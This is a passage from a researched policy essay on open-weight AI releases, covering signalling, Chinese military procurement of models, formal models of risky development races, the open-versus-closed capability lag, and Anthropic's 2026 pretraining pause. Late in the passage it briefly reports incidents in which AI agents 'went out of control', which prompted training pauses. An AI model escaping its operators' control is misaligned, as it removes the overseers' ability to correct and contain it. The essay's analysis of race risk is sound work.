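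Jamison and Yu estimate that openness costs companies more in the short term than it brings in. But a company that expects to recover the money through wider adoption would make the same investment under a hostile government.

It is also unclear who is sending the signal. *Decoding Intentions*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, cautions that signals can be noisy and may confuse some audiences. It also points out that AI companies' motives may differ from those of their home governments, which adds to the noise. Observers don't always separate the two. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

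If foreigners attribute companies' models to their government, they might attribute the companies' openness to it too. They might also see that openness as a threat. The House report calls China's open-weight releases a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and the chairmen saw giving the models away as part of the danger.

Even if a state gave up a lot by releasing a model, the release might not show that its intentions are peaceful, for two reasons that Patell and Guest describe. First, very advanced AI might shift the balance of power. A hostile state that expected to dominate its rivals later would gain so much from their trust that it would gladly give away a model now. Second, leaders and their aims change, and publishing this year's model does not commit a state to publishing the next one or using it peacefully. A firm promise to keep publishing would be more reassuring,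 but Beijing has not made one.

### When armies use open models

Military use of open models is a test of whether rivals can tell peaceful AI from threatening AI. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for a bill that could have prevented American developers from publishing weights. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* argued that China's use of the model, Llama 1, was no threat because it dated from early 2023 and China already had many models as good as American ones or better.

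The reply shows how knowing a model's actual capability can correct an exaggerated fear. Anyone could check how capable Llama 1 was, so McCaul's critics did not have to rely on assurances from Meta or the PLA. But they could check only the model that the Chinese researchers started from. Meta could not see what those researchers built with it, even though they could study everything Meta had published.

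The House report covers the Chinese military's interest in Chinese models, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes an annex about Zhipu. People associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. With "moderate confidence," they took the visits as a sign of a link between the unit and Zhipu, but they did not report what the two sides discussed. The visits are a reason for suspicion, but they don't establish that Zhipu built anything for the unit.

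The military's purchasing records are more specific. In October 2024 it sought Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network. A request in May named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models for writing software and building AI agents on a network with no internet connection. On 2 July the military sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records and clinical decisions. On 10 July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration." These notices show what the military wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

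DeepSeek could have served in both the clinic and the cyber range, so a foreign analyst could not have told the two projects apart by examining the model's weights. The purchase notices made the difference clear. Hickey recommends studying how states use and deploy AI systems as well as the models themselves, which requires evidence like these notices.

The PLA could get Chinese AI without open weights, since a developer could supply it with a closed model and foreigners might never learn of it. But public weights make it easier for a military unit to install several companies' models on an isolated network without the developers' help. They also help rivals estimate the danger. American testers can download the same DeepSeek model, train it for hacking and measure how much it improves. Their result could be too low because they don't have the PLA's data or know its methods, but it is a better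 basis for planning than a guess about a model they have never run.

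## What models of risky races say about visibility and closeness

Publishing a model's weights lets rivals see more of what the developer has achieved, and those who are behind can use the model to catch up. In most mathematical models of risky races, a narrower gap between competitors makes a disaster more likely. Visibility lowers the risk when luck plays a large part in who wins, but can raise it when a small advantage decides the outcome.

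### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), which describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team that performs best builds the AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

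A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival wins safely. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, say that enmity might be high because the states are already hostile or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would threaten a state's security. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks to build the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

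The assumption that safety precautions slow developers down is realistic for AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

### How a narrower gap cuts safety

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the better performer always wins. The leader would like to take full precautions, but if it takes too many, the laggard can overtake it by taking fewer. Let Δ be the gap in capability between them. The leader then settles on a safety level of

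*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

This is the gap divided by enmity, or 1 if the division gives a larger number.

With a gap of 0.6 and enmity of 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.67, which leaves a disaster risk of 0.33. It goes no higher because the laggard would then try to win. At 0.67, a laggard that lets the leader win gets 0.1 if the leader's AI works, or 0.067 on average. To win, it would have to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just under 0.067. Its AI would then almost certainly cause a disaster, so trying to win is worth no more than losing. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level of almost 0.2, which is worth more than the 0.08 it would get by losing.

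If the gap narrows to 0.2, a laggard facing the same leader could win while keeping its own safety at almost 0.47, which makes overtaking very attractive. The leader can discourage this only by cutting its own safety to 0.22. The disaster risk then rises from 0.33 to 0.78, although neither side has become more hostile or worse at building AI safely.

How a release affects the gap depends on who publishes. When the leader publishes, the laggard can use the leader's work directly. When Moonshot publishes a Kimi model, building the model has already narrowed Moonshot's gap with the American leaders. Publication most clearly affects developers further behind, who can start from Moonshot's model instead of their own.

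A release could also change enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals might become less hostile if they shared technologies or discoveries. But in the example above, enmity would have to fall from 0.9 to 0.3 to keep the leader's safety at 0.67 after the gap narrowed to 0.2. One free model is unlikely to improve relations that much, and it may worsen them, since the chairmen in the House report saw Chinese releases as an attempt to make other countries dependent.

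### How luck softens the danger

In the model so far, the better performer is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because research involves luck. They gave each state a chance of winning that depends on the two performance levels, *k*₁ and *k*₂:

P(state 1 wins) = exp(*m k*₁) / [exp(*m k*₁) + exp(*m k*₂)]

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that performs better by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% of the time if *m* is 6, and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

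When decisiveness is low, a state that cuts corners takes on more risk of disaster for only a slightly better chance of winning. For two equally capable states, the payoffs lead to a safety level of 2/(*m e*), capped at 1, where *m* is decisiveness and *e* is enmity. With enmity at 0.9, both states take full precautions if *m* is 2, but their safety falls to 0.37 if *m* is 6 and to 0.11 if *m* is 20.

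Luck also changes the effect of a narrower gap. The table gives the disaster risk in a race between two states that know each other's capability, again with enmity at 0.9.

| Gap in capability | Risk if *m* is 6 | Risk if the better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

When luck affects who wins, narrowing the gap from 0.6 to 0.2 still makes the race more dangerous, but it adds less than half as much risk as it does without luck. At a gap of 0.6, luck makes the race slightly more dangerous, because a laggard that has taken few precautions sometimes wins.

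Decisiveness can change as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much closer to a bomb another year of work would bring them, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain of what building a bomb would require. The United States increased its spending until the Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of GDP in 1944, and it went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

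It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, which describes most new language models. Developers also spend heavily on computing power because they expect it to produce better models. But Chinese companies with fewer advanced chips have come within a few points of the best American models, so resources don't fully determine the order. The race may also be more decisive for automated AI research, where a slightly earlier breakthrough might give its owner a lasting lead, than for chatbots, where a slightly better product doesn't win the whole market.

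### What changes when rivals can see each other

Both groups of researchers compared three situations. Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. For two teams in a race that the better performer always wins, their formulas give these disaster risks:

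| Enmity | Range of capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 to 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0 to 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

In the top row, making capabilities public doubles the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team assumes it is probably ahead and takes precautions. A weak team takes risks, but it wins only if its rival is weak too. If all capabilities are public, two strong teams that see they are close both cut corners. When capability varies widely, two teams are more likely to be close than to both be weak, so secrecy is safer.

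Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information", but their formulas show that it doesn't always hold. In the bottom row, where enmity is lower and capability varies less, making capabilities public reduces the risk. The safest column isn't a useful guide to policy, because it requires developers not to know their own abilities, and AI companies test their own models.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race looks safer with public capabilities once luck affects who wins. Their model represents the decisiveness of the race as *m*, and luck matters less as *m* rises. In their plot of the risks for enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public capabilities made the race safer than private ones when *m* was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that "there is no information hazard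 unless the race is highly decisive."

Public knowledge of capabilities is dangerous mainly because it makes closely matched rivals cut corners. If capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that think they are probably behind. When the race is less decisive, meaning that luck matters more, both groups gain less from cutting corners. The closely matched rivals quickly become more careful, while the weak states do so more slowly. Public knowledge therefore becomes the safer option as decisiveness falls.

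The summary also cites evidence from AI, where leading laboratories regularly published their results but still invested in safety, even though Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts a race to the bottom. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the laboratories might have invested even more in safety if they had known less about one another. The leading American companies have also since become more secretive about their best models.

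An open-weight release only partly shifts a race from private to public knowledge of capabilities, because rivals can already test hosted models. Capability in these formulas also means a state's underlying ability to do research, which depends on its resources and skills, and one published model is only partial evidence of that ability. The effect of openness is therefore probably smaller than the differences between the last two columns of the table.

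### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their argument with four cases. They classified each by whether capabilities were public and whether the laggard was close to a capable leader, then judged how much risk the laggard took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
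| **Public capabilities** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example of dangerous secrecy, and argue that credible information about Soviet missiles might have prevented it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four.

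The United States kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union did not have the lead it had feared, and it had more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of a hidden Soviet lead can explain why the build-up started, but not why it continued.

The space race shows how a public demonstration can speed up a close rival. Before the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. Afterwards he prioritized the delayed American satellite project. A test in December failed, but the United States launched its first satellite in January 1958.

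Sputnik made Soviet progress visible in a close race, but unlike an open-weight release, it didn't give the other side the technology. Americans reacted to seeing what the Soviet Union could do. A closed AI model that anyone could test might have a similar effect.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states openly accept that they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up. Even countries with the technical ability to build a bomb, such as Argentina and Brazil, have held back. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is because everyone can see that a race would be futile. But the treaty also offers peaceful nuclear technology, and states that break it risk international retaliation. These incentives might keep states from racing even if they knew less about one another's weapons.

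South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had five more by 1990. Its rivals didn't know how far behind they were, so its progress didn't prompt them to build their own. This fits the idea that secrecy can prevent a close race. But South Africa was also trying to avoid isolation and punishment, and it was not competing with a particular leader to be first.

The four cases illustrate the mechanisms, but they can't show how often each one operates, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each box of the table.

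### When the laggard gambles

Closeness looks more favourable in the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. At each step, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. If it waits long enough, it masters the technology and can use it without risk.

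Stafford and colleagues plot an example in which a state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys the most powerful version of the technology it can, but only a 1% chance if it deploys a version one level below its limit. Suppose the leader has reached the second of three levels of knowledge and the laggard is still at the first. The laggard can compete only by deploying its best version, which carries the 11% risk. Once it reaches the second level, it can deploy an equally powerful version at a 1% risk.

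A lagging state that hates its rival and has a reasonable chance of winning will take risks without waiting to catch up. The leader may then deploy its technology sooner, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, both states can be more careful, and the shared risk falls.

The result reverses if the laggard is less hostile or too weak to win by gambling. The laggard then waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare such races to a running contest in which runners can cheat by taking a shortcut. Runners who are level may not risk getting caught, and those far behind give up. A runner slightly behind the leaders might win, but only by cheating.

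This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' result mainly because Stafford and colleagues' model includes change over time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capability is fixed, so a laggard cannot catch up and has no reason to wait, while the leader can always stay ahead by giving up enough safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard may win from behind, but it may also become safer by learning more.

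The comparison does depend on how well the states coordinate. A race can have several equilibria, some riskier than others, and Stafford and colleagues looked at the least risky one. Real rivals may not manage to settle on it.

Stafford and colleagues also consider what would happen if great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other. Bitter enemies with the same knowledge would take fewer risks than if one were slightly behind. But openness would also enable laggards that had been too weak to compete to join the race, which could make it much more dangerous. By this reasoning, an open-weight release might lead a country already close to the leader to take fewer risks, but also draw in another that previously had no chance.

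The argument that catching up makes a laggard safer, because it understands the technology better, applies less well to open weights. A state that downloads a model gets its capabilities at once, but not the developer's experience of building it. It can study the model, but at first it may have a powerful system it understands poorly. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the risk is highest when a state deploys technology at the limit of its understanding.

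Releases that spread safety methods can also have mixed effects. If a powerful technology becomes somewhat safer, states that had avoided it may start to use it. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states deployed their most powerful versions whenever the risk per attempt was below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither did so unless it had fully mastered the technology. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although further reductions would eventually make the race safer.

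An experiment gives some support to the idea that laggards gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could take a safe step forward or an unsafe one that was one and a half times as long and earned more money. Unsafe steps raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

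Players who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe steps more often, and those who were ahead chose them less often. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the pattern was statistically significant in one full version of it but not in another. They had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

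A clearer pattern was that players were more likely to take an unsafe step after seeing their opponent take one. Visibility might therefore spread risky behaviour as well as knowledge of capabilities. But players could see each other's choices in every version of the experiment, so it can't show whether secrecy would have made them more careful. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas the worst AI accidents could hurt everyone.

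### How well the assumptions fit AI

All these models have a single winner, as does the one in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), where exactly one of two countries develops AI that can replace human thinking in most important tasks. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that laggards may benefit from the leader's work and that several races may be going on at once.

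The assumption fits the view that the first country with very powerful AI will dominate the rest. It fits today's market less well, since several companies sell strong models at the same time. A company that falls a month behind loses some customers but can win them back with its next release, so it has less reason to take extreme risks than a state that expects to lose everything if it falls behind.

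In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues began with the same assumption but also tried a version in which the loser's safety counts for up to half of the total. The race became more dangerous, because each state bore more of the consequences of its rival's carelessness and gained less from its own precautions. This version is closer to a world of open weights, where a state that is behind can still run and modify a powerful model.

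The assumption of two players is especially doubtful for open releases, because a published model can bring in new players. In Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which allow for more teams, going from two teams to five raises the disaster risk from 0.27 to 0.51 when enmity is 0.9, capabilities range from 0 to 3, and everything is public. The risk rises because the leader's expected gap over the next-best team shrinks. If capabilities are private, extra teams can make the race safer, since a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against many others.

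*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a more recent model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), in which dividing an industry's resources among more companies also shifts effort towards speed. But not everyone who downloads an open-weight model joins the race. A well-funded laboratory that uses Qwen to train a rival model might put pressure on frontier developers, but a hospital that adapts it for patient records does not.

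Capability is fixed in both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. An open release matters partly because it changes what other developers can do, so researchers have to represent it by comparing two races, one with a wide gap and one with a narrow gap. This comparison leaves out how long the laggard needs to absorb the released model and whether the leader pulls away again meanwhile. In the online discussion *A model of AI development*, one reader of Armstrong and colleagues' paper asked, relatedly, what would happen if the race had several rounds, so that teams' choices revealed what they knew. Another complained that the paper's model ignored the damage accidents do to a developer's reputation.

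*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and a disaster becomes possible when the better of the companies' models gets ahead of it. Both companies earn money until then, so there is no single winner. A laggard that catches up doesn't directly add danger, because the danger depends only on how far the better model is ahead of safety research.

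If the danger is small, both companies race. If it is large enough, they can slow down without a formal agreement, because a disaster would end both companies' profits. Visibility helps them slow down, because a company that can hide its progress until it deploys an AI model can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and so is more tempted to speed up. The models in which each side chooses its level of safety only once don't include this advantage of visibility.

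In *Racing to Ruin*, another paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), each company advances until it decides to stop for good. If its rival takes too long to notice, stopping achieves little, and both may continue until there is a disaster. Faster detection generally helps, but when companies trust each other only moderately, it can encourage each to wait for the other to stop first.

Open weights give these companies only some of the visibility they would need, because a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what the developer is training now. If a company published every model promptly, though, a hidden lead would have less time to grow.

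## Whether open releases use up the leader's time for safety

In most formal models of risky races, a leader far ahead of its rivals can take more precautions without losing its lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) that openness narrows this lead, so the leader may lose the time it needs to make a very powerful AI safe.

### Bostrom's argument

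Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and research ideas as soon as possible. If every developer has these, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the frontier. An open-weight release usually reveals less about how to build a model, but it gives other developers a finished one.

A leader in a close race can't easily pause. Suppose some of the safety work depends on the details of the finished AI and takes six months. A leader that is a year ahead can do that work and still be first, but one that is three months ahead would be giving up its place, perhaps to a less careful developer. The more developers are close behind, the more likely at least one of them is to skip the safety work, and the harder it is for them all to agree to wait.

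The leader also can't easily accept a weaker AI in exchange for a safer one. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With a large lead, a developer could use the slow version for a while and look for a better method, or try to get other countries to hold back too. Without that lead, using the slow version would put it behind.

Bostrom used a simple calculation to show why large groups lose some of their advantage when ideas are public. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. The chance that a group of *n* researchers finds them all within *y* years is

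P = [1 − exp(−*r n y*)]ᵏ

If *r y* is 0.1, a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any one idea, and a group of ten has a 63% chance. If building the AI requires three ideas and nobody publishes, the group is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is only 6.6 times as likely to succeed. Bostrom calls this model too simple to be realistic. It also leaves out the chips a small group would need to train anything.

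Openness might also bring powerful AI sooner and leave everyone less time to prepare, though Bostrom expected this effect to be modest. He added that safety research is already fairly open, so greater openness would speed it up less than other AI research. He still thought openness about safety techniques in particular was probably good.

One reply is that a close race might be safer, because many AIs of similar ability could keep any single one from doing great damage. Bostrom doubted this because several AIs would not necessarily stay under human control, and they might all have the same flaw if their developers had started from the same code. The concern about shared flaws applies directly to derivatives of a published model.

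The argument depends on three claims:

1. The leader has a lead that is long enough to be useful.
2. Open releases shorten it.
3. The leader would have spent the lost time on safety.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how many months open-weight models trail closed models in hacking skills, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge and others for people with ten or more years of experience. The most capable open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was released in June and did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

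AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck because it cannot keep track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step. The networks had no active defenders. AISI also did not try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

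The comparison also stops just before April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from February, which doesn't show how long an open-weight model will take to match those from April. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. An open-weight model can therefore be only a few months behind and still be much less capable if the frontier has just advanced.

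The research group Epoch AI estimated that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months in general ability. Epoch measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

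Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its test scores to estimate their uncertainty, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open-weight models. If the model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. The average gap was eight points. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, a pace at which it gains eight points in about seven months.

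The true gap may be larger still. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. Its index also leaves out models that closed developers have not released.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that lists its research on the subject, includes two newer estimates. The table compares them with the others.

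| Source and date | Ability tested | Release lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

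The October figure is for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It does not prove that open-weight models have fallen further behind since July, because Epoch and AISI used different tests. Not all measures show a narrowing gap, either. AISI's hacking figures fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch's general estimate rose from the three-month average it found between January 2023 and October 2025.

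Single tests can give very different impressions of the lag, and one would suggest there is none. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known software flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures suggest that the best closed models are usually four to seven months ahead of the best open-weight ones. Bostrom's six months of safety work would take up most or all of that lead. The leading company's actual lead could be longer, though, because it may use a model internally for months before selling access.

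### How open weights help followers catch up

A published model immediately moves a follower closer to the frontier, but does not necessarily speed up the follower's own progress. Suppose a laboratory 18 months behind the frontier downloads a model that is only six months behind. If it cannot improve the model, it will be a year behind after another six months. The next release brings it back to six months behind. As long as such releases continue, anyone with enough chips to run the models can stay within about a year of the frontier.

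To get closer than that, a follower has to improve on what it downloads. Chinese laboratories did this after starting from Meta's Llama. By mid-2025, American releases offered the leading Chinese developers much less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, scored 141 on Epoch's index, while a Qwen model Alibaba published in July scored 146. The margins of error overlap, but Alibaba had little reason to replace its own model with OpenAI's.

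Chinese open-weight models now also help American companies. These companies build products on Qwen and Kimi, which puts little pressure on the leader, but Nvidia's use of DeepSeek's models to train Nemotron is closer to what Bostrom feared.

Followers have other ways to catch up, which would remain if everyone kept their weights private:

- **Research papers and technical reports.** Z.ai built GLM-5.2 on its own GLM-5 and adapted DeepSeek's sparse attention, a technique that reduces the work of processing long texts, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A competitor can copy a technique like this from a good description, although published code and weights make it easier.
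- **Experience.** Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives Z.ai's own skill as the simplest explanation for its success. The first GLM model dates from March 2021, about two years before Llama.
- **Staff.** Bostrom noted that employees and interns carry ideas with them when they change jobs.
- **Distillation.** American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their closed models.

Chips matter too, but they explain less than one might expect. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, though it calls this figure speculative. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many. If the GPT-5 estimate is roughly right, Moonshot made up for the difference with better methods, better data or other people's work, but the scores do not show how much each contributed.

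The second claim in Bostrom's argument therefore holds best for developers that are far behind and have enough chips to use what they download.

### When the nearest rival is closed

A leader can wait only as long as its lead over its nearest rival allows. Let *L*(closed) be its lead over the nearest developer of closed models, and *L*(open) its lead over the nearest developer that publishes its models or builds on published ones. The longest delay it can afford is

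*D* = min[*L*(closed), *L*(open)]

If the leader is two months ahead of another closed developer and six months ahead of the best open-weight one, it can delay for two months to do safety work before the closed rival catches up. An open release that cuts the six-month lead to five doesn't shorten that time unless it also helps the closed rival.

This example is close to the situation in May 2026. The table shows scores from Epoch's index and converts the differences into months at a rate of 14 points a year.

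| Model | Score | Months behind GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6 | 6.6 |

Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the order of the American companies is uncertain. But all four scored closer to one another than OpenAI did to Moonshot. If OpenAI had wanted to pause that month, it would have had to worry about Google and Anthropic before Moonshot.

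Open-weight rivals would matter more if the American companies slowed down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models safer. Under such an agreement, the members' lead over Chinese developers, rather than *L*(closed), would limit how long they could delay.

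A year or two is longer than any lag in the first table. However, most of the limit on the leader's time for safety would come from the ability of Chinese laboratories, which would be just as close behind if they kept their weights private. Open releases would add competition from other developers that build on Chinese models, including American ones that had stayed out of the agreement.

### Whether leaders spend a lead on safety

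On 30 November 2026, Anthropic gave an unusually clear example of a leading company using some of its lead for safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

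A six-week pause in pretraining equals 35% of a four-month lag and 20% of a seven-month one. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He did not say whether the openness of the Chinese models affected the decision to pause.

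These percentages overstate how much of its lead Anthropic gave up, because its other research continued. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or between 1% and 2.5% of a lag of four to seven months. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

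The estimate covers only the effect on capabilities, not what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better protection against theft could be worth far more than three days, since theft of the weights would erase much of the company's lead at once.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. According to Lifland, doing this throughout a rapid acceleration of AI research would have a larger effect than the six-week delay, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, because even if six more generations of models follow, as he supposes, the waits would total only 12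 weeks.

Anthropic's choice does not settle whether open releases keep leaders from waiting longer. Anthropic had a few months' lead at most and used part of it. A company with a two-year lead might do much more safety work, or might just earn more money before its rivals caught up. No leading company in 2026 had such a lead, so there is no direct evidence either way.

Companies feel the pressure that Bostrom described. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. The statement now has 1,386 signatures. The signatories evidently do not expect their employers to solve the problem by using an existing lead to take more time for safety.

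On the other hand, the recent pauses came when the lag was short. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced pauses in training after a series of incidents in which AI agents went out of control. Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement for the pauses. AISI's tests suggest that open-weight models were by then closer behind in hacking than they had been in 2025. A short lag therefore does not make pausing impossible. The companies' fear of more capable models may have outweighed the pressure to compete.

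Followers sometimes wait too, which gives the leader back some of its time for safety. Axios reported that in August 2026 Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Abdullahi wrote in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company was holding off on releasing the weights to finish its safety work. By mid-October, Epoch was listing GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking.

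A formula from Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, helps explain why a leader might not wait even when waiting would be good for society. A laboratory's payoff from a release policy is

*U* = π − χ*J*

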